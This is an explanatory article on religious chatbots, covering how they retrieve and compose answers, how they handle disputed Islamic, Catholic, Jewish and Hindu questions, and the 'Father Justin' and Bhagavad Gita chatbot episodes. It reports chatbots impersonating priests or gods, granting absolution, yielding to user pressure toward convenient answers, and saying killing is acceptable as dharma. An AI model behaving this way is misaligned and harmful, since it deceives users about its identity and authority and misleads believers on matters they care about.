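# Religious chatbots and disputed questions of interpretation

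## How a religious chatbot produces an answer, and what makes a question disputed

A religious chatbot is a conversational AI system offered to the public for questions that arise within a particular religion. Its makers may be a company, a group of volunteers, a religious organisation or a government department. Users ask how to pray, what they may eat, how to divide an estate or what a verse means. Those released since 2023 run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. These chatbots will attempt to answer almost any question. Father Justin, a chatbot from the American organisation Catholic Answers, played a priest, and several Indian chatbots answer as the god Krishna from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture.

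The survey *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) compares seventeen Islamic products and proposes classifying them along five axes. Its terms include hadith, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did, and fatwa, which is a non-binding opinion on Islamic law that a qualified scholar, called a mufti, gives to a questioner.

| Axis | Range | Products in the survey |
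|---|---|---|
| Governance | State-backed, commercial, or grassroots and open-source | HUMAIN Chat (Saudi Arabia); Ask AiDeen (inside the Muslim Pro app); Ansari Chat |
| Scope | Quran only, hadith, law, or general guidance | QuranGPT; HadithGPT; WisQu; IslamicGPT |
| Authority posture | Educational tool with disclaimers, or replies that resemble a fatwa | ChatILM; SheikhGPT |
| Technical grounding | Search in a set of texts, special training of the model, or no disclosure | Ansari Chat; HUMAIN Chat; Maarifa AI |
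| Sectarian encoding | Sunni, Shia, Salafi, Sufi and others | WisQu (Shia) |

The first four axes would apply equally well to a Catholic or a Jewish chatbot. The fifth is coarse, because Sunni Islam alone has four main schools of law, or madhhabs (the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali). Two Sunni chatbots could sit at the same point on every axis and still give a user opposite answers. Explaining how requires looking at the way each chatbot produces its answers.

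### The parts of the system

Most of these chatbots disclose little about how they work. One exception is Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic and English system from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) document it in detail in *Fanar-Sadiq*, including its default settings.

A religious chatbot is built on a general language model, which its makers often rent. The setup guide for Ansari, for example, lists an OpenAI access key among its requirements. The model has its own defaults on questions of religious law. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a set of test questions, includes 800 items that mention no school of law and have four correct options, one for each Sunni school. The option the model picks shows which school it defaults to.

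The maker of a chatbot adds system instructions to the model, a text that accompanies every question and that the user normally never sees. It may be one line or many pages, and the difference affects the answers. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on moral dilemmas under three conditions. With no mention of the user's religion, the models defaulted to secular, therapeutic advice. A single line identifying the user as a practising adherent produced a faithful first answer, but the models tended to give way once the user pressed for a more convenient one. A counsellor's guide that drew on the tradition's own sources improved both the first answer and the resistance to pressure. However, every dilemma in the test has a known faithful answer, so the results are evidence about settled matters and only weak evidence about disputed ones.

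Fanar-Sadiq's instructions for legal questions require the model to state the scope of a ruling, separate the ruling from its evidence, rank its sources (the Quran first, then sound hadith, then scholarly consensus, then analogy), and acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict.

The persona, the character the chatbot plays, is often just one sentence in the same instructions. One of the test prompts in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), a study of Islamic rulings, begins "You are an Islamic Scholar specialized in answering questions." That sentence affects the manner of the reply and, presumably, how much a user trusts it, but it gives the model no religious text.

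The chatbot has to answer from a collection of texts called a corpus. Fanar-Sadiq's contains the Quran, hadith collections, classical legal works, recent fatwas and scholarly articles. Abbas and colleagues give its size as more than 50,000 documents in one passage and more than 500,000 in another. Somebody chose those documents, and on a disputed point that choice can decide the answer before a user asks the question.

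No model can take in a corpus of that size with each question, so the system searches it first and the model writes from the passages found. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the online magazine MuslimMatters, in *Faith and Algorithms*, compares it to an open-book test. Before the search, Fanar-Sadiq uses a classifier to sort each question into one of nine types, such as a request for a legal ruling, a Quranic verse or an inheritance calculation, so that it can send each type to a different module. The classifier picked the right type for 90.1% of a sample of about 700 real user questions. Requests for legal rulings were the largest group in that sample, at 31.4%.

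The search itself is arithmetic. A second model turns the question and every passage into lists of 4,096 numbers, *q* and *d*, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A score near 1 means that the two texts are about much the same thing. Fanar-Sadiq's retriever drops passages that score below 0.3, and by default the legal module uses at most twelve documents. The score doesn't reliably show which school a passage comes from, let alone whether its author is right, so twelve close matches could all belong to one school. Fanar-Sadiq enforces some diversity among sources, which should help, but two websites can follow the same school.

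The model composes the answer from these documents. Fanar-Sadiq runs it at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps it close to the most likely wording, and then links citation tags in the text to their source documents. Ahmad sees the main danger at this stage, because developers optimise most such systems for a single fluent, coherent response, which tends to make legitimate disagreement look like consensus. Classical Islamic legal theory separates definitive evidence (*qat'i*) from presumptive evidence (*zanni*), and jurists often add caveats about uncertainty, context or minority views. Ahmad points out that in a chatbot's prose, an invented claim, a weak hadith and a well-established but contested ruling can look equally authoritative.

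The disclaimer comes last. Abbas and colleagues state that Fanar-Sadiq does not replace qualified scholars or issue binding fatwas. Ansari's documentation says that it "can get things wrong". MuslimMatters reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar, the Cairo seat of Sunni learning, agree that AI cannot replace a human jurist. Such a disclaimer lowers the standing that the maker claims for an answer, but it does not supply the views of any jurists the answer left out.

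### Errors, disagreements and reformers

News reports about religious chatbots run together three things that call for different remedies.

A chatbot can be plainly wrong about a settled teaching, meaning a point on which a religion's recognised authorities agree. The Catholic Church requires water for baptism, so a chatbot that approves another liquid is wrong, and no school of Catholic thought supports its answer. Chatbots can also make plain errors about sources. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm asked four AI systems whether Muhammad said "Seek knowledge even unto China". Hadith scholars regard the saying as very weak or as a fabrication. ChatGPT correctly called it inauthentic but attributed it to the wrong book. Better texts and better checking can fix mistakes like these.

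In a dispute between recognised positions, more than one answer is correct by the religion's own standards. Islamic law calls the recognised disagreement of qualified jurists *ikhtilaf*, and Ahmad stresses that such disagreement is expected in the tradition and often considered productive. *SAHM* (2026), a test of Islamic finance, reports significant dispute between schools in 289 questions, or 14.4%. The share was 22% for zakat, the obligatory alms, which the schools calculate differently, and 8% for riba, the usury or interest that Islamic law forbids. For disputed questions, the test accepts any legitimate ruling. These figures cover only finance, and the rate may well be different for matters of worship, but even at one question in seven a chatbot would meet such disputes every day.

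Disputes between official teaching and reformers are the hardest to classify. In 1994 Pope John Paul II declared that the Catholic Church has no authority to ordain women as priests and that Catholics must hold this definitively. Catholics who campaign for women priests do not accept that he closed the question. The hierarchy would see a chatbot that lists both views side by side as presenting dissent as an option, but one that gives only the official teaching conceals a disagreement among informed Catholics. Neither answer is neutral, because the two sides disagree about whether the question is still open.

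A "contested interpretation" is a reading or ruling on which recognised authorities, or informed members of the same religion, disagree. Whose disagreement counts depends on who has the right to settle the question, and religions differ greatly on who that is.

### Who may decide

Catholicism is comparatively clear about who can settle a disputed question. The magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, can settle a point for the whole church. A parish priest explains and applies its teaching but cannot change it. Official teachings vary in weight, and theologians may differ where the magisterium has left a question open. A Catholic chatbot that gives one answer may therefore just be reporting the official teaching, provided it also accurately conveys how much weight that teaching carries.

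No single authority settles religious questions for all Sunni Muslims. Muftis answer questions, usually within a school of law, and a questioner may ask another mufti. States appoint official muftis, whose authority extends no further than the country's borders and may not cover the whole country. Holm asked her four systems whether a Hanafi ruling automatically applies to Muslims worldwide, and all four correctly answered no. If a Sunni chatbot gives one answer without naming the school it follows, the choice of school has therefore been made for the user.

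Orthodox Judaism also lacks a central court. A Jew with a question of religious law (*halakha*) takes it to a rabbi, who may pass a hard case to a more learned decisor (*posek*). The ruling (*psak*) applies to that person in those circumstances, and the questioner ordinarily follows it even though another community's rabbi might have ruled differently. When a chatbot tells a user what they must do, it takes over the role of a particular rabbi who knows the user.

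Hinduism is the least centralized of the four, with no body that could rule for all Hindus. Authority runs through lineages of teachers, each with its own commentaries. The non-dualist philosopher Shankara read the Bhagavad Gita as teaching that the self and the ultimate reality are one, while Ramanuja, some centuries later, read the same verses as describing a personal God on whom distinct souls depend. A chatbot that answers as Krishna implicitly claims more authority than either philosopher, and a devotee who objects to its answer has no higher office to complain to.

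### A funeral without a body

Suppose a woman in Leeds wants to know whether her family may hold the Muslim funeral prayer for a grandmother who has died in Lahore. A congregation normally performs this prayer with the body in front of it. FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions that Atif and colleagues compiled with the answers of all four Sunni schools, includes the general question of whether the funeral prayer is prescribed for an absent person. Abu Hanifa and Malik, for whom the Hanafi and Maliki schools are named, held that it is not, while al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it is.

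They all argue from the same event. When the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, died, Muhammad announced the death to his followers the same day and led them out to the prayer ground. He arranged them in rows and said "God is great" four times, as in a funeral prayer, though the body was in Africa. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, a Malaysian state body, cites the report from al-Bukhari and Muslim, the two hadith collections that Sunnis respect most.

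For the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools this is a precedent. Abu Hanifa and Malik answered that it was a special privilege of the Prophet. Later Hanafi jurists added explanations, which Azam sets out in *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?* for the online school SeekersGuidance. Ibn al-Humam argued that the Negus's bier rose into Muhammad's presence, so the congregation prayed behind a leader who could see the body and the case was no exception. Ibn Abidin mentions another possibility, that "prayer" here means only a supplication from afar. The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, in a passage that IslamQA quotes, calls the report authentic and faultless and says the other side has no valid answer to it. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof, which the Shafi'is and Hanbalis place on whoever claims a privilege for the Prophet.

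Describing the dispute over funeral prayer in absentia as two schools against two simplifies it. Rasheed writes in *Funeral Prayer in Absentia* that the Shafi'i rule requires the person praying to be outside the town of the deceased. Azam reports that the Hanbalis permit the prayer while the Shafi'is recommend it. KnowIslam's *Burial in Absentia?* records a further view, also attributed to Ahmad ibn Hanbal and favoured by the medieval theologian Ibn Taymiyya, that nobody should perform the prayer in absentia if a funeral prayer has already taken place.

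In a system like Fanar-Sadiq, the classifier should recognise the question as a request for a ruling and pass it to the legal module. The system then searches for passages about absent funerals. If the results are mostly pages like Azam's, the model will have Hanafi reasoning to work from; if Rasheed's page comes up, it will have a Shafi'i rule. The ranking of sources will not settle the question, because both sides accept the same hadith. The instruction to acknowledge conflict helps only if the search finds both sides. The woman in Leeds will receive one of four kinds of answer.

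The chatbot may give her a single answer that presents one position as the religion's position: "No. The funeral prayer requires the presence of the body." Many Hanafi scholars would answer the same way. But if her family is Shafi'i, the reply would lead them to skip a prayer that their school recommends, and they couldn't tell this from the reply. An unqualified yes would lead a Hanafi family to perform a prayer that its school considers invalid. Naming the school avoids much of this problem. Darul Ifta Birmingham, a Hanafi fatwa service in England, also answers no in *Janazah of the Body Which Not Present*, but adds that this is the position of the Hanafi school.

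Parallel answers set out two or more recognised positions and identify who holds each: "The Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe it. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do, on the precedent of the Negus." Azam's own page comes close to this, with the Hanafi ruling and its reasons, then the Hanbali and Shafi'i positions, and a request that readers respect the difference. A chatbot giving this kind of answer can attribute a view to the wrong school, drop a condition such as Rasheed's, or leave the user with no idea how to choose. If it routinely lists several views, it may also invent a second position on a question that has only one.

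In a referral, the chatbot leaves the decision to a human authority: "Please ask an imam or a mufti of your school." *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI tools reached no common ruling on whether Islam permits music, but repeatedly urged users to follow qualified scholars and to avoid "fatwa shopping", the search for a mufti who will give the convenient answer. Referral is well justified when the facts are personal. Atif and colleagues distinguish a ruling, the established position of a school, from a fatwa, which takes account of a questioner's situation, and the woman in Leeds arguably wants a fatwa. But the choice of authority may determine the answer. If the chatbot refers her to Darul Ifta Birmingham, she will be told no. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, in *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484*, approved the prayer during Malaysia's Covid-19 restrictions for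 people who had died outside the state, and also for mourners who could not go in person. Saying only "ask a scholar" avoids steering her, but may be useless to someone who knows no scholar and has a funeral this week.

Finally, abstention means that the chatbot declines to answer or says that it does not know. Islamic scholarship values this highly, and Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. They also found that prompts with dire warnings about mistakes could make some models abstain on most Arabic questions. But "I don't know" would be an odd answer to the question about the absent funeral, since standard reference works give the positions of the four schools. It would also confuse a system's lack of information with disagreement among jurists who have the information. Atif and colleagues argue that abstaining is not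 enough in financial and social matters, where a competent system must identify what is missing from a question and ask for it. Here that would mean asking the woman which school her family follows and whether anyone in Lahore has already prayed over her grandmother.

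## Giving the chatbot a priest's identity: Father Justin

A persona changes what users see and hear without adding any religious text to the chatbot. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation near San Diego that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released Father Justin, a chatbot that looked and talked like a parish priest. It withdrew the priest persona the next day but kept the chatbot, so the episode is unusually useful for understanding the effect of a persona by itself.

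### The launch and the retreat

Catholic Answers receives far more questions than its staff can answer. Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest ‘Father Justin’* (2024) reports that some years before Father Justin, the organization took down a question-and-answer feature on its website because thousands of queries were swamping its apologists, the staff who argue the case for the faith. In The Pillar's interview *I just have to take my lumps*, chief operating officer Jon Sorensen said Catholic Answers undertook the project because his team wanted to learn how AI works and because many people who write in never use the site's search engine. The experiment cost about $10,000, not counting staff time.

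According to Christian (2024), in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*, the idea came from an AI consultant who listened to the organisation's radio show. The first character was a Franciscan friar called Brother Geppetto, with the Basilica of St Francis in Assisi behind him. Sorensen's team kept the background but replaced the friar with a parish priest, partly because a Franciscan might seem to favour one order's spirituality. They named the priest after Justin Martyr, a second-century convert who wrote in defence of Christianity.

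The app based its answers on the organisation's own library of articles, talks and tracts. Sorensen's team also wrote instructions and a backstory for the character. He regarded the backstory as a safeguard because he thought a well-defined character would stray less. The developers tested the app with questions from real callers to the radio show, and Chris Costello, the director of information technology, told Christian that the answers differed from the radio hosts' but were still accurate. Sorensen said that testing lasted six months and involved thousands of people, while Costello said the whole development took four or five months. Nobody on the staff had expected a user to ask for absolution.

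Users registered with an email address and a phone number, received an access code, and spoke into a computer's microphone; they couldn't type. The chatbot replied in speech, with a transcript. A reporter from the *National Catholic Register* had to shout, and the software recognized "Eucharist" as "caressed" and "Communion" as "commute".

In its announcement, Catholic Answers promised "faithful and educational answers" and warned that the app was no substitute for a priest, a teacher or a spiritual adviser. Costello was confident that users would not mistake the character for a human. The Pillar puts the launch on a Monday, which would have been 22 April, but an OSV News report in the magazine America dates the announcement to Tuesday 23 April, as does Catholic Answers' post on X. By Wednesday, about 1,000 people an hour were using the app.

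At about 5 p.m. Eastern time that Wednesday, Catholic Answers posted *Just “Justin” for Now*, a statement by its president, Check (2024). Check wrote that a new lay character would follow within a week or so and that the priest would be called just "Justin" until then. A few hours later, the same grey-bearded figure returned, wearing a button-down shirt.

### The recorded replies

The Pillar's interviewer had tried the app before speaking to Sorensen. Father Justin claimed to have been a priest for 25 years and to belong to the Diocese of Assisi. It took the interviewer's "confession", set a penance and recited the words of absolution. It also agreed that in an emergency a parent could baptise a baby with Gatorade, a sports drink.

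In *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, written for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai reports that Father Justin made similar claims: that it was a real priest, lived in Assisi and had felt a calling from a young age. Sorensen thought his team had probably written much of this life story, and the address looks like a leftover from Brother Geppetto. Father Justin also called itself "as real as the faith we share", a line Futurism put under its headline. Al-Sibai had asked about Israel and Palestine, and the speech recognition presumably turned "Israel" into "is real".

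Katie Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, posted on X that she had got the chatbot to claim that a living bishop had ordained it and to offer to hear her confession, absolve her and marry her. *The rise and fall of the AI 'Father Justin'* quotes one absolution. The penitent confessed to anger about AI chatbots in inappropriate places, and Father Justin assigned three Our Fathers as penance and then recited the formula of absolution.

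Other users met refusals. When OSV News asked whether Father Justin could forgive sins, it replied that as a Catholic priest it had that authority. But it declined to hear a confession, because the sacrament "requires a personal encounter", and recommended a local church. It then explained that "as an AI" it couldn't connect the reporter with one. *Electric Priest*, in The Lamp, describes a test in which the app was also clear, in normal conversation, that it could not confer sacraments. The article concludes that other users had simply pressed harder. Users could therefore form opposite impressions of the app depending on how many questions they asked.

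The story that Father Justin approved of marriage between siblings comes from a first-hand report, which describes something less than approval. Hamilton, in *Catholic Answers' AI Priest "Father Justin"*, traces it to screenshots that a user posted on X on 23 April. She had told the chatbot that she was going to marry her brother. It gave her advice on preparing for marriage and objected only at her third attempt, although being siblings is an absolute bar to marriage. The caption, which Know Your Meme preserves, thanks it for explaining "how I can prepare for my marriage to my brother". It isn't certain whose screenshots they were, because Hamilton credits Conrad with the post in his text but cites Simcha Fisher, a Catholic writer, in his reference list. The Lamp says the chatbot "tacitly approved" of the match, though by Hamilton's description it did eventually object.

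These replies contradict settled Catholic teaching, which holds that a sacrament requires the right material, words and minister. For baptism the material is water. The Church bases this on Jesus's words about being born of water and the Spirit, and therefore considers that it has no power to substitute anything else. In 1241 Pope Gregory IX told the archbishop in Norway that babies baptised in beer because water was short had not been validly baptised. The Pillar's question was tricky because an emergency does relax the requirement for the minister. Anyone may then baptise, even a non-Christian, provided they use water and intend what the Church intends. A model that had learned the general idea that emergencies relax the rules could easily have applied it to the material instead.

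Loyola Marymount University's *Confession to a Computer?* quotes the theologian Thomas Rausch, who was discussing an "AI Jesus" installation, as saying that canons 965 and 966 of Church law allow only a priest to hear confessions, and that he also needs the Church's authorisation. Catholics believe that Christ gave the apostles the power to forgive sins and that bishops hand it on through ordination. Father Justin gave OSV News almost exactly this explanation, and the doctrine was correct. The error came from the persona's claim "I am a priest", which together with that doctrine implies that Father Justin can absolve. Better texts would not have prevented it, since any sound Catholic work on confession will confirm that priests absolve. The persona also explains the offer to officiate at Conrad's wedding, but not the mistake about Gatorade, because the rule that baptism requires water is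 the same for a priest and a layman.

The reply on sexual ethics is a different case because it concerns a dispute between official Catholic teaching and reformers. Al-Sibai calls Father Justin a "hardliner" for telling Futurism that the Church teaches that masturbation is "a grave moral disorder". That closely follows the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, though some Catholic theologians argue against the teaching. Father Justin accurately attributed the position to the Church. The part of the reply that Al-Sibai quotes does not mention that anyone disagrees.

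### Questions on which Catholics disagree

Most testers were looking for mistakes and had little reason to ask about subjects on which Catholics disagree. The Lamp's writer was also looking for mistakes but asked harder questions, and spent about two hours on them.

The first few questions were meant to elicit sympathy for sedevacantism, the belief that recent popes were not true popes. Father Justin flatly rejected it. The chatbot also handled questions about papal heresy, the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, whose reforms traditionalists still contest, and Carlo Maria Viganò, an archbishop who had publicly attacked Pope Francis. The writer then asked about abortion, blessings for homosexual couples and whether Freemasons are automatically excommunicated. After dozens of attempts, the writer had found "not a single answer about which I could reasonably complain".

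A hostile tester's failure is some evidence that the library and the instructions worked well on ordinary doctrine. But for most questions the article gives the writer's verdict and no transcript, and the verdict reflects only whether an answer sounded orthodox to one Catholic. The question about blessings is an example. Four months earlier, the Vatican had allowed priests to give short, informal blessings to same-sex couples, and bishops across Africa had declined to follow. A reply that gave only the Vatican's rule could have passed the writer's test, and so could one that also reported the bishops' refusal, but only the second would have shown a user that Catholics disagree.

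The article does quote one answer about Cardinal Raymond Burke, an American critic of Pope Francis. In 2014 Francis moved him from the head of the Vatican's highest court to a largely ceremonial post. Asked why Burke had lost his office, Father Justin replied that Burke "was not removed from his office in the sense of a dismissal" and that assignments can change for various reasons. The writer admired the diplomacy. Catholics who think Francis punished Burke would recognise the answer as one side's account presented as neutral fact.

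In another answer, about the Trinity, Father Justin warned that every analogy falls short, then offered water, ice and steam as an example. The writer did not object to this analogy, though many theology teachers warn students against it because it suggests a single God who takes three forms in turn, an ancient heresy called modalism.

A reader's comment under the interview in The Pillar is the best sign that the chatbot could handle a recognised dispute. The reader had asked it how Thomists and Molinists differ on predestination, and called the reply "awesome" and concise. Thomists, who follow Thomas Aquinas, hold that God's grace achieves its effect by its own power. Molinists, who follow the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, hold that God knows what every person would freely choose in any circumstances and gives grace in light of that knowledge. Pope Paul V ended a long official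 inquiry in 1607 without choosing between them, and Catholics may still hold either view.

Father Justin could produce parallel answers, at least when a user named both schools and asked for the contrast. A more revealing test would have asked only how God predestines people, because a user who has never heard of Molina depends on the chatbot to mention that there are two permitted views. No published test of Father Justin asked the question this way.

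### From priest to layman

Check said his organisation chose a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and out of respect for the clergy. Costello wanted a figure who would seem "authoritative yet approachable", and Sorensen wanted something recognisably Catholic.

They dropped him for practical reasons. Check wrote that the character should not distract from the app's purpose. Sorensen didn't necessarily share the critics' concerns but wished to avoid scandal, which in Catholic usage means leading others to do wrong. Check later told Christian that anyone could see the figure wasn't a real priest, and that the launch was at best "a misstep or failure to read the room". Some reports, including ChurchLeaders' *Silicon Valley Bishop, Two Catholic AI Experts Weigh in on AI Evangelization*, describe an apology. In his statement, Check called the feedback helpful but did not apologize.

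Father Mike Palmer, a priest of the Congregation of Holy Cross, wrote that the app should have been a plain search engine and that the avatar only caused confusion and invited mockery. Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author who has worked in programming, blamed poor testing. She told OSV News that a request for absolution was an obvious case to plan for, and she wondered whether the chatbot would try to consecrate a piece of bread. National Catholic Reporter records a worry that Catholics would turn to chatbots instead of going to confession. One reader of The Pillar, however, found the outrage embarrassing because the avatar was so obviously fake.

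In *Why the AI ‘priest’ — ‘Fr. Justin’ — failed*, Shadle criticized Check's main reason, pointing out that a priest's authority comes from ordination, not knowledge. Even an ignorant priest can grant absolution, which no layman can do, however learned. A clerical collar was therefore the wrong way to tell users that the answers were well informed, if that was the aim.

Her point also matters for disputed questions, because ordination gives a parish priest no power to settle what the magisterium has left open. His opinion on predestination, like a lay theologian's, is only as good as the arguments behind it. A user who hears a single view from a figure in a cassock may still take it for the Church's own. This seems likely, but nobody measured it in this case.

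After Justin stopped appearing in priest's clothes, PC Gamer's *Catholic 'media ministry' defrocks AWOL AI priest* (2024) repeated the earlier questions about confession, sibling marriage and Gatorade. Justin said to find a real priest for confession and answered no to the other two. When Al-Sibai asked about its past, Justin denied ever having been a priest, a deacon or a bishop. It called itself a lay theologian who had dedicated his life to studying the faith, and added that it was an AI and "not a real man". The Lamp's writer then argued to Justin that laypeople can baptise and Justin is a layperson, so Justin can baptise. The same reasoning, applied to a priest, had produced the absolutions, but this time Justin rejected the second premise and described itself as a virtual assistant.

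The new persona, or the instructions that came with it, seems to have ended the sacramental claims. That change does not explain the correct answer on Gatorade. Check's staff presumably fixed that error separately, since he had promised to fix deficiencies quickly as users reported them.

Neither Check nor Sorensen announced a different library, a different model or a new rule for handling disagreement among Catholics. Sorensen was willing to drop the avatar and keep the app as "just another chatbot", which suggests that he saw the character as a matter of presentation. If he was right, a question about Burke or about blessings would have gone to the same model, drawing on the same texts, and the lay character would have given much the same answer as the priest. Nobody put a set of disputed questions to both characters, so this remains an inference.

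The clerical persona remained in use. *In the confessional with PriestChat* (Figge, 2026) describes PriestChat.com, a website that offers an AI priest.

### Chatbots that speak as Jesus

Other developers have gone beyond a priest's identity and built chatbots that play Jesus. In *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots' challenge for theology* (2025), the South African philosopher Anné Verhoef examined five of them (AI Jesus, Virtual Jesus, Jesus AI, Text with Jesus and Ask Jesus). He applied the same six questions to each: how it introduces itself on its web page, how it greets a user, who it says it is, who develops and endorses it, whether there is a hell, and whether it is free.

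Three of the five chatbots replied without qualification that they were the Son of God. Text with Jesus also answered as Jesus Christ, although a disclaimer at the foot of its web page denies any divine insight or consciousness. Only Ask Jesus was more modest, calling itself "a humble vessel". Verhoef found no church backing any of them. All five carried advertisements, and Text with Jesus also sold subscriptions for $50 a year, according to his popular account in Daily Maverick, *There bot for the grace of god* (2025).

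Hell was the only disputed doctrine in the study. Christians disagree about whether the damned suffer forever or cease to exist, and some believe that God will save everyone in the end. Three of the chatbots said outright that hell exists, but they described it differently. AI Jesus spoke of eternal torment, Virtual Jesus of eternal separation from God, and Jesus AI only of a place where those who reject God's love go after death. Text with Jesus called it a heavy topic and moved on to God's love, and Ask Jesus began by saying that the question had stirred many hearts and minds. None of the five sets out the different Christian positions in Verhoef's abbreviated quotations.

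Verhoef attributes the variation to different data and training. That may be right, but different system instructions on the same rented model could also produce it, as could chance, since he reports only one reply from each chatbot. The study has no chatbot without the Jesus persona for comparison, so it can't isolate the persona's effect. He also argues that advertising will gradually push these products towards the most popular theology. The incentive is real, but a single round of questions can't show change over time.

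Nine months before Father Justin appeared, the anthropologist Webb Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro had named such products "godbots". In *Deus ex machina*, Keane and Shapiro (2023) start from the fact that nobody can usefully explain how a language model reaches its answers, because a full explanation would be at least as long and complicated as the model. People have long treated inexplicable sources as divine. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, for example, traditionalists read animal entrails when they face hard moral or political questions. Chatbots also reply as though there were only one answer, and give no sources. Keane and Shapiro conclude that users surrender their own judgement to a machine whose answers really come from human beings.

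Father Justin supports part of this argument. Under the Church's rules no chatbot can hold a priest's authority, so any authority it gained from the collar was borrowed. The claim that users surrender their judgement is harder to confirm. The users who left a record were journalists, professors and jokers, who spotted the errors at once but are the wrong people to test the claim on. Check wrote that thousands had used the app. His organisation's logs might show whether anyone confessed in earnest, but he has not published any such evidence. The app did not always hide its sources, either. When the *Register* asked why Catholics should go to church on Sunday, Father Justin quoted three Bible passages that a reader could look up.

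Keane's favourite example suggests that the persona may matter less than the word "godbot" implies. In the University of Michigan interview *Are you there, AI?* (2023), he chooses AskDelphi, which bases moral advice on the crowdsourced judgements of ordinary people. It has an oracle's name but doesn't speak as a god, and when he tried it the answers were "clear and decisive", with no alternatives. He insists that secular people are drawn to such answers too. If he is right, a confident single answer carries authority whoever appears to give it, and dressing Justin as a layman did not solve that problem.

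The two authors want chatbots to show some of their evidence, present their answers as probabilities and stop talking like divine beings. Showing evidence would help with a disputed doctrine, but probabilities would not help much. A user who asks about predestination needs to know that Thomists and Molinists disagree about it, and a 60% probability for one side would mean nothing.

The demand about divine speech applies more strongly to a chatbot that plays Jesus than to one that plays a priest. A priest can say that the Church permits two views, but Jesus can hardly say that theologians are divided about hell. Chatbots that answer as Krishna have the same problem. In these roles a chatbot must give either a definite answer or a vague one, and Verhoef's five replies split that way, three to two, though five replies are very little evidence. Text with Jesus partly addresses the problem by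 letting users pick a "preferred faith tradition", which influences the replies. Verhoef expects such tailoring to become a larger part of what these companies sell. It keeps a Catholic from receiving Baptist teaching by accident, but a Catholic and a Baptist could ask the same question and each get their own church's answer from Jesus in the first person, with no indication that he had told the other something different.

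## Answering from scripture alone: the Bhagavad Gita chatbots

Father Justin drew on a library of articles by Catholic writers explaining their church's teaching. The Bhagavad Gita chatbots, which appeared in India about a year earlier, answer from a scripture that comes with little or no explanation, and several of them speak as the god who delivers it.

The Gita is a 700-verse dialogue within the *Mahabharata*, an epic about a war between two branches of a royal family. The warrior prince Arjuna sees his relatives and teachers in the enemy ranks and refuses to fight. His charioteer, Krishna, changes Arjuna's mind with a long discourse on duty, the soul and devotion. Hindus have disagreed for well over a thousand years about what Krishna's teaching requires of other people.

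### A weekend project

Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old software engineer at Google in Bengaluru, released GitaGPT at the beginning of 2023. Ali's *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?*, in the Indian news site The Quint, dates the launch to early February, while the technology publication Rest of World dates it to January. The search box read "What troubles you, my child?" in imitation of Krishna. At least four rivals soon followed, some with nearly the same name, including Vikas Sahu's gitagpt.in and Anant Sharma's gitagpt.org. Kishan Kumar's version takes the role of Krishna, and another has a flute, Krishna's instrument, in the background.

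The Gita chatbots ran on GPT-3, a language model that developers could pay OpenAI to use. Ali describes Vineet's as "trained" on one English edition of the Gita, but also reports that these chatbots had no training in the conventional sense and kept the general behaviour of OpenAI's models. GPT-3 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, much less than the whole Gita in English, so a developer who wanted it to work from the text had to send it a few verses with each question. The chatbots' makers probably chose the verses with some form of the search method that Fanar-Sadiq uses on a far larger corpus. GPT-3's original training also included translations of the Gita, so a quoted verse doesn't prove that the chatbot looked anything up.

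Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, told Ali that such a chatbot would cost less than $10 to make, since the scripture is free, and $5 to $10 a month to run. He must have had a small audience in mind. In Open's *god in the machine*, Vineet says that some 100,000 users sent GitaGPT about 10 million queries in the first month. That averages a hundred queries per user, and the daily average is more than six times the highest daily traffic that Ali reports for any of the chatbots, so the true number may well be lower. Vineet had vowed not to make money from GitaGPT, couldn't keep paying for the model, and shut it down after about three months.

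Vineet had not consulted any Hindu scholars. He chose the edition, *Bhagavad-gita As It Is* by A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, because he thought it better than other English translations. Prabhupada founded the International Society for Krishna Consciousness (ISKCON), known as the Hare Krishna movement, which belongs to a devotional school from Bengal. Despite the title, he translated and explained the verses as that school understands them, with Krishna as the supreme personal God. A follower of the non-dualist Shankara would object to much of this interpretation. Vineet had in effect picked a school for all his users, and nothing in the reports suggests that he told them he had.

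### Questions about killing and caste

In May 2023, Nadia Nooreyezdan reported for Rest of World that three of the chatbots she tested answered that it was acceptable to kill someone if doing so was one's dharma, a word that covers duty, right conduct and the order of the world. She also found answers with no filter against casteism or misogyny. Two months later, CBC's *India's religious chatbots condone violence using the voice of god* (2023) reported the same answer about killing from "several" of the bots. *Hindu AI Chatbots Justify Violence Using Religious Texts*, by the campaigning group Atheist Republic, names GitaGPT and Bhagavad Gita AI as two that gave this answer and says each quoted a verse, but does not identify the verses.

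In one exchange that circulated at the time, a user asked Bhagavad Gita AI whether it was justified "to sacrifice a life" to save dharma, and the chatbot called this selfless service and a noble deed. The user may have meant someone else's life, but a reader could as easily think the question and answer were about giving up one's own.

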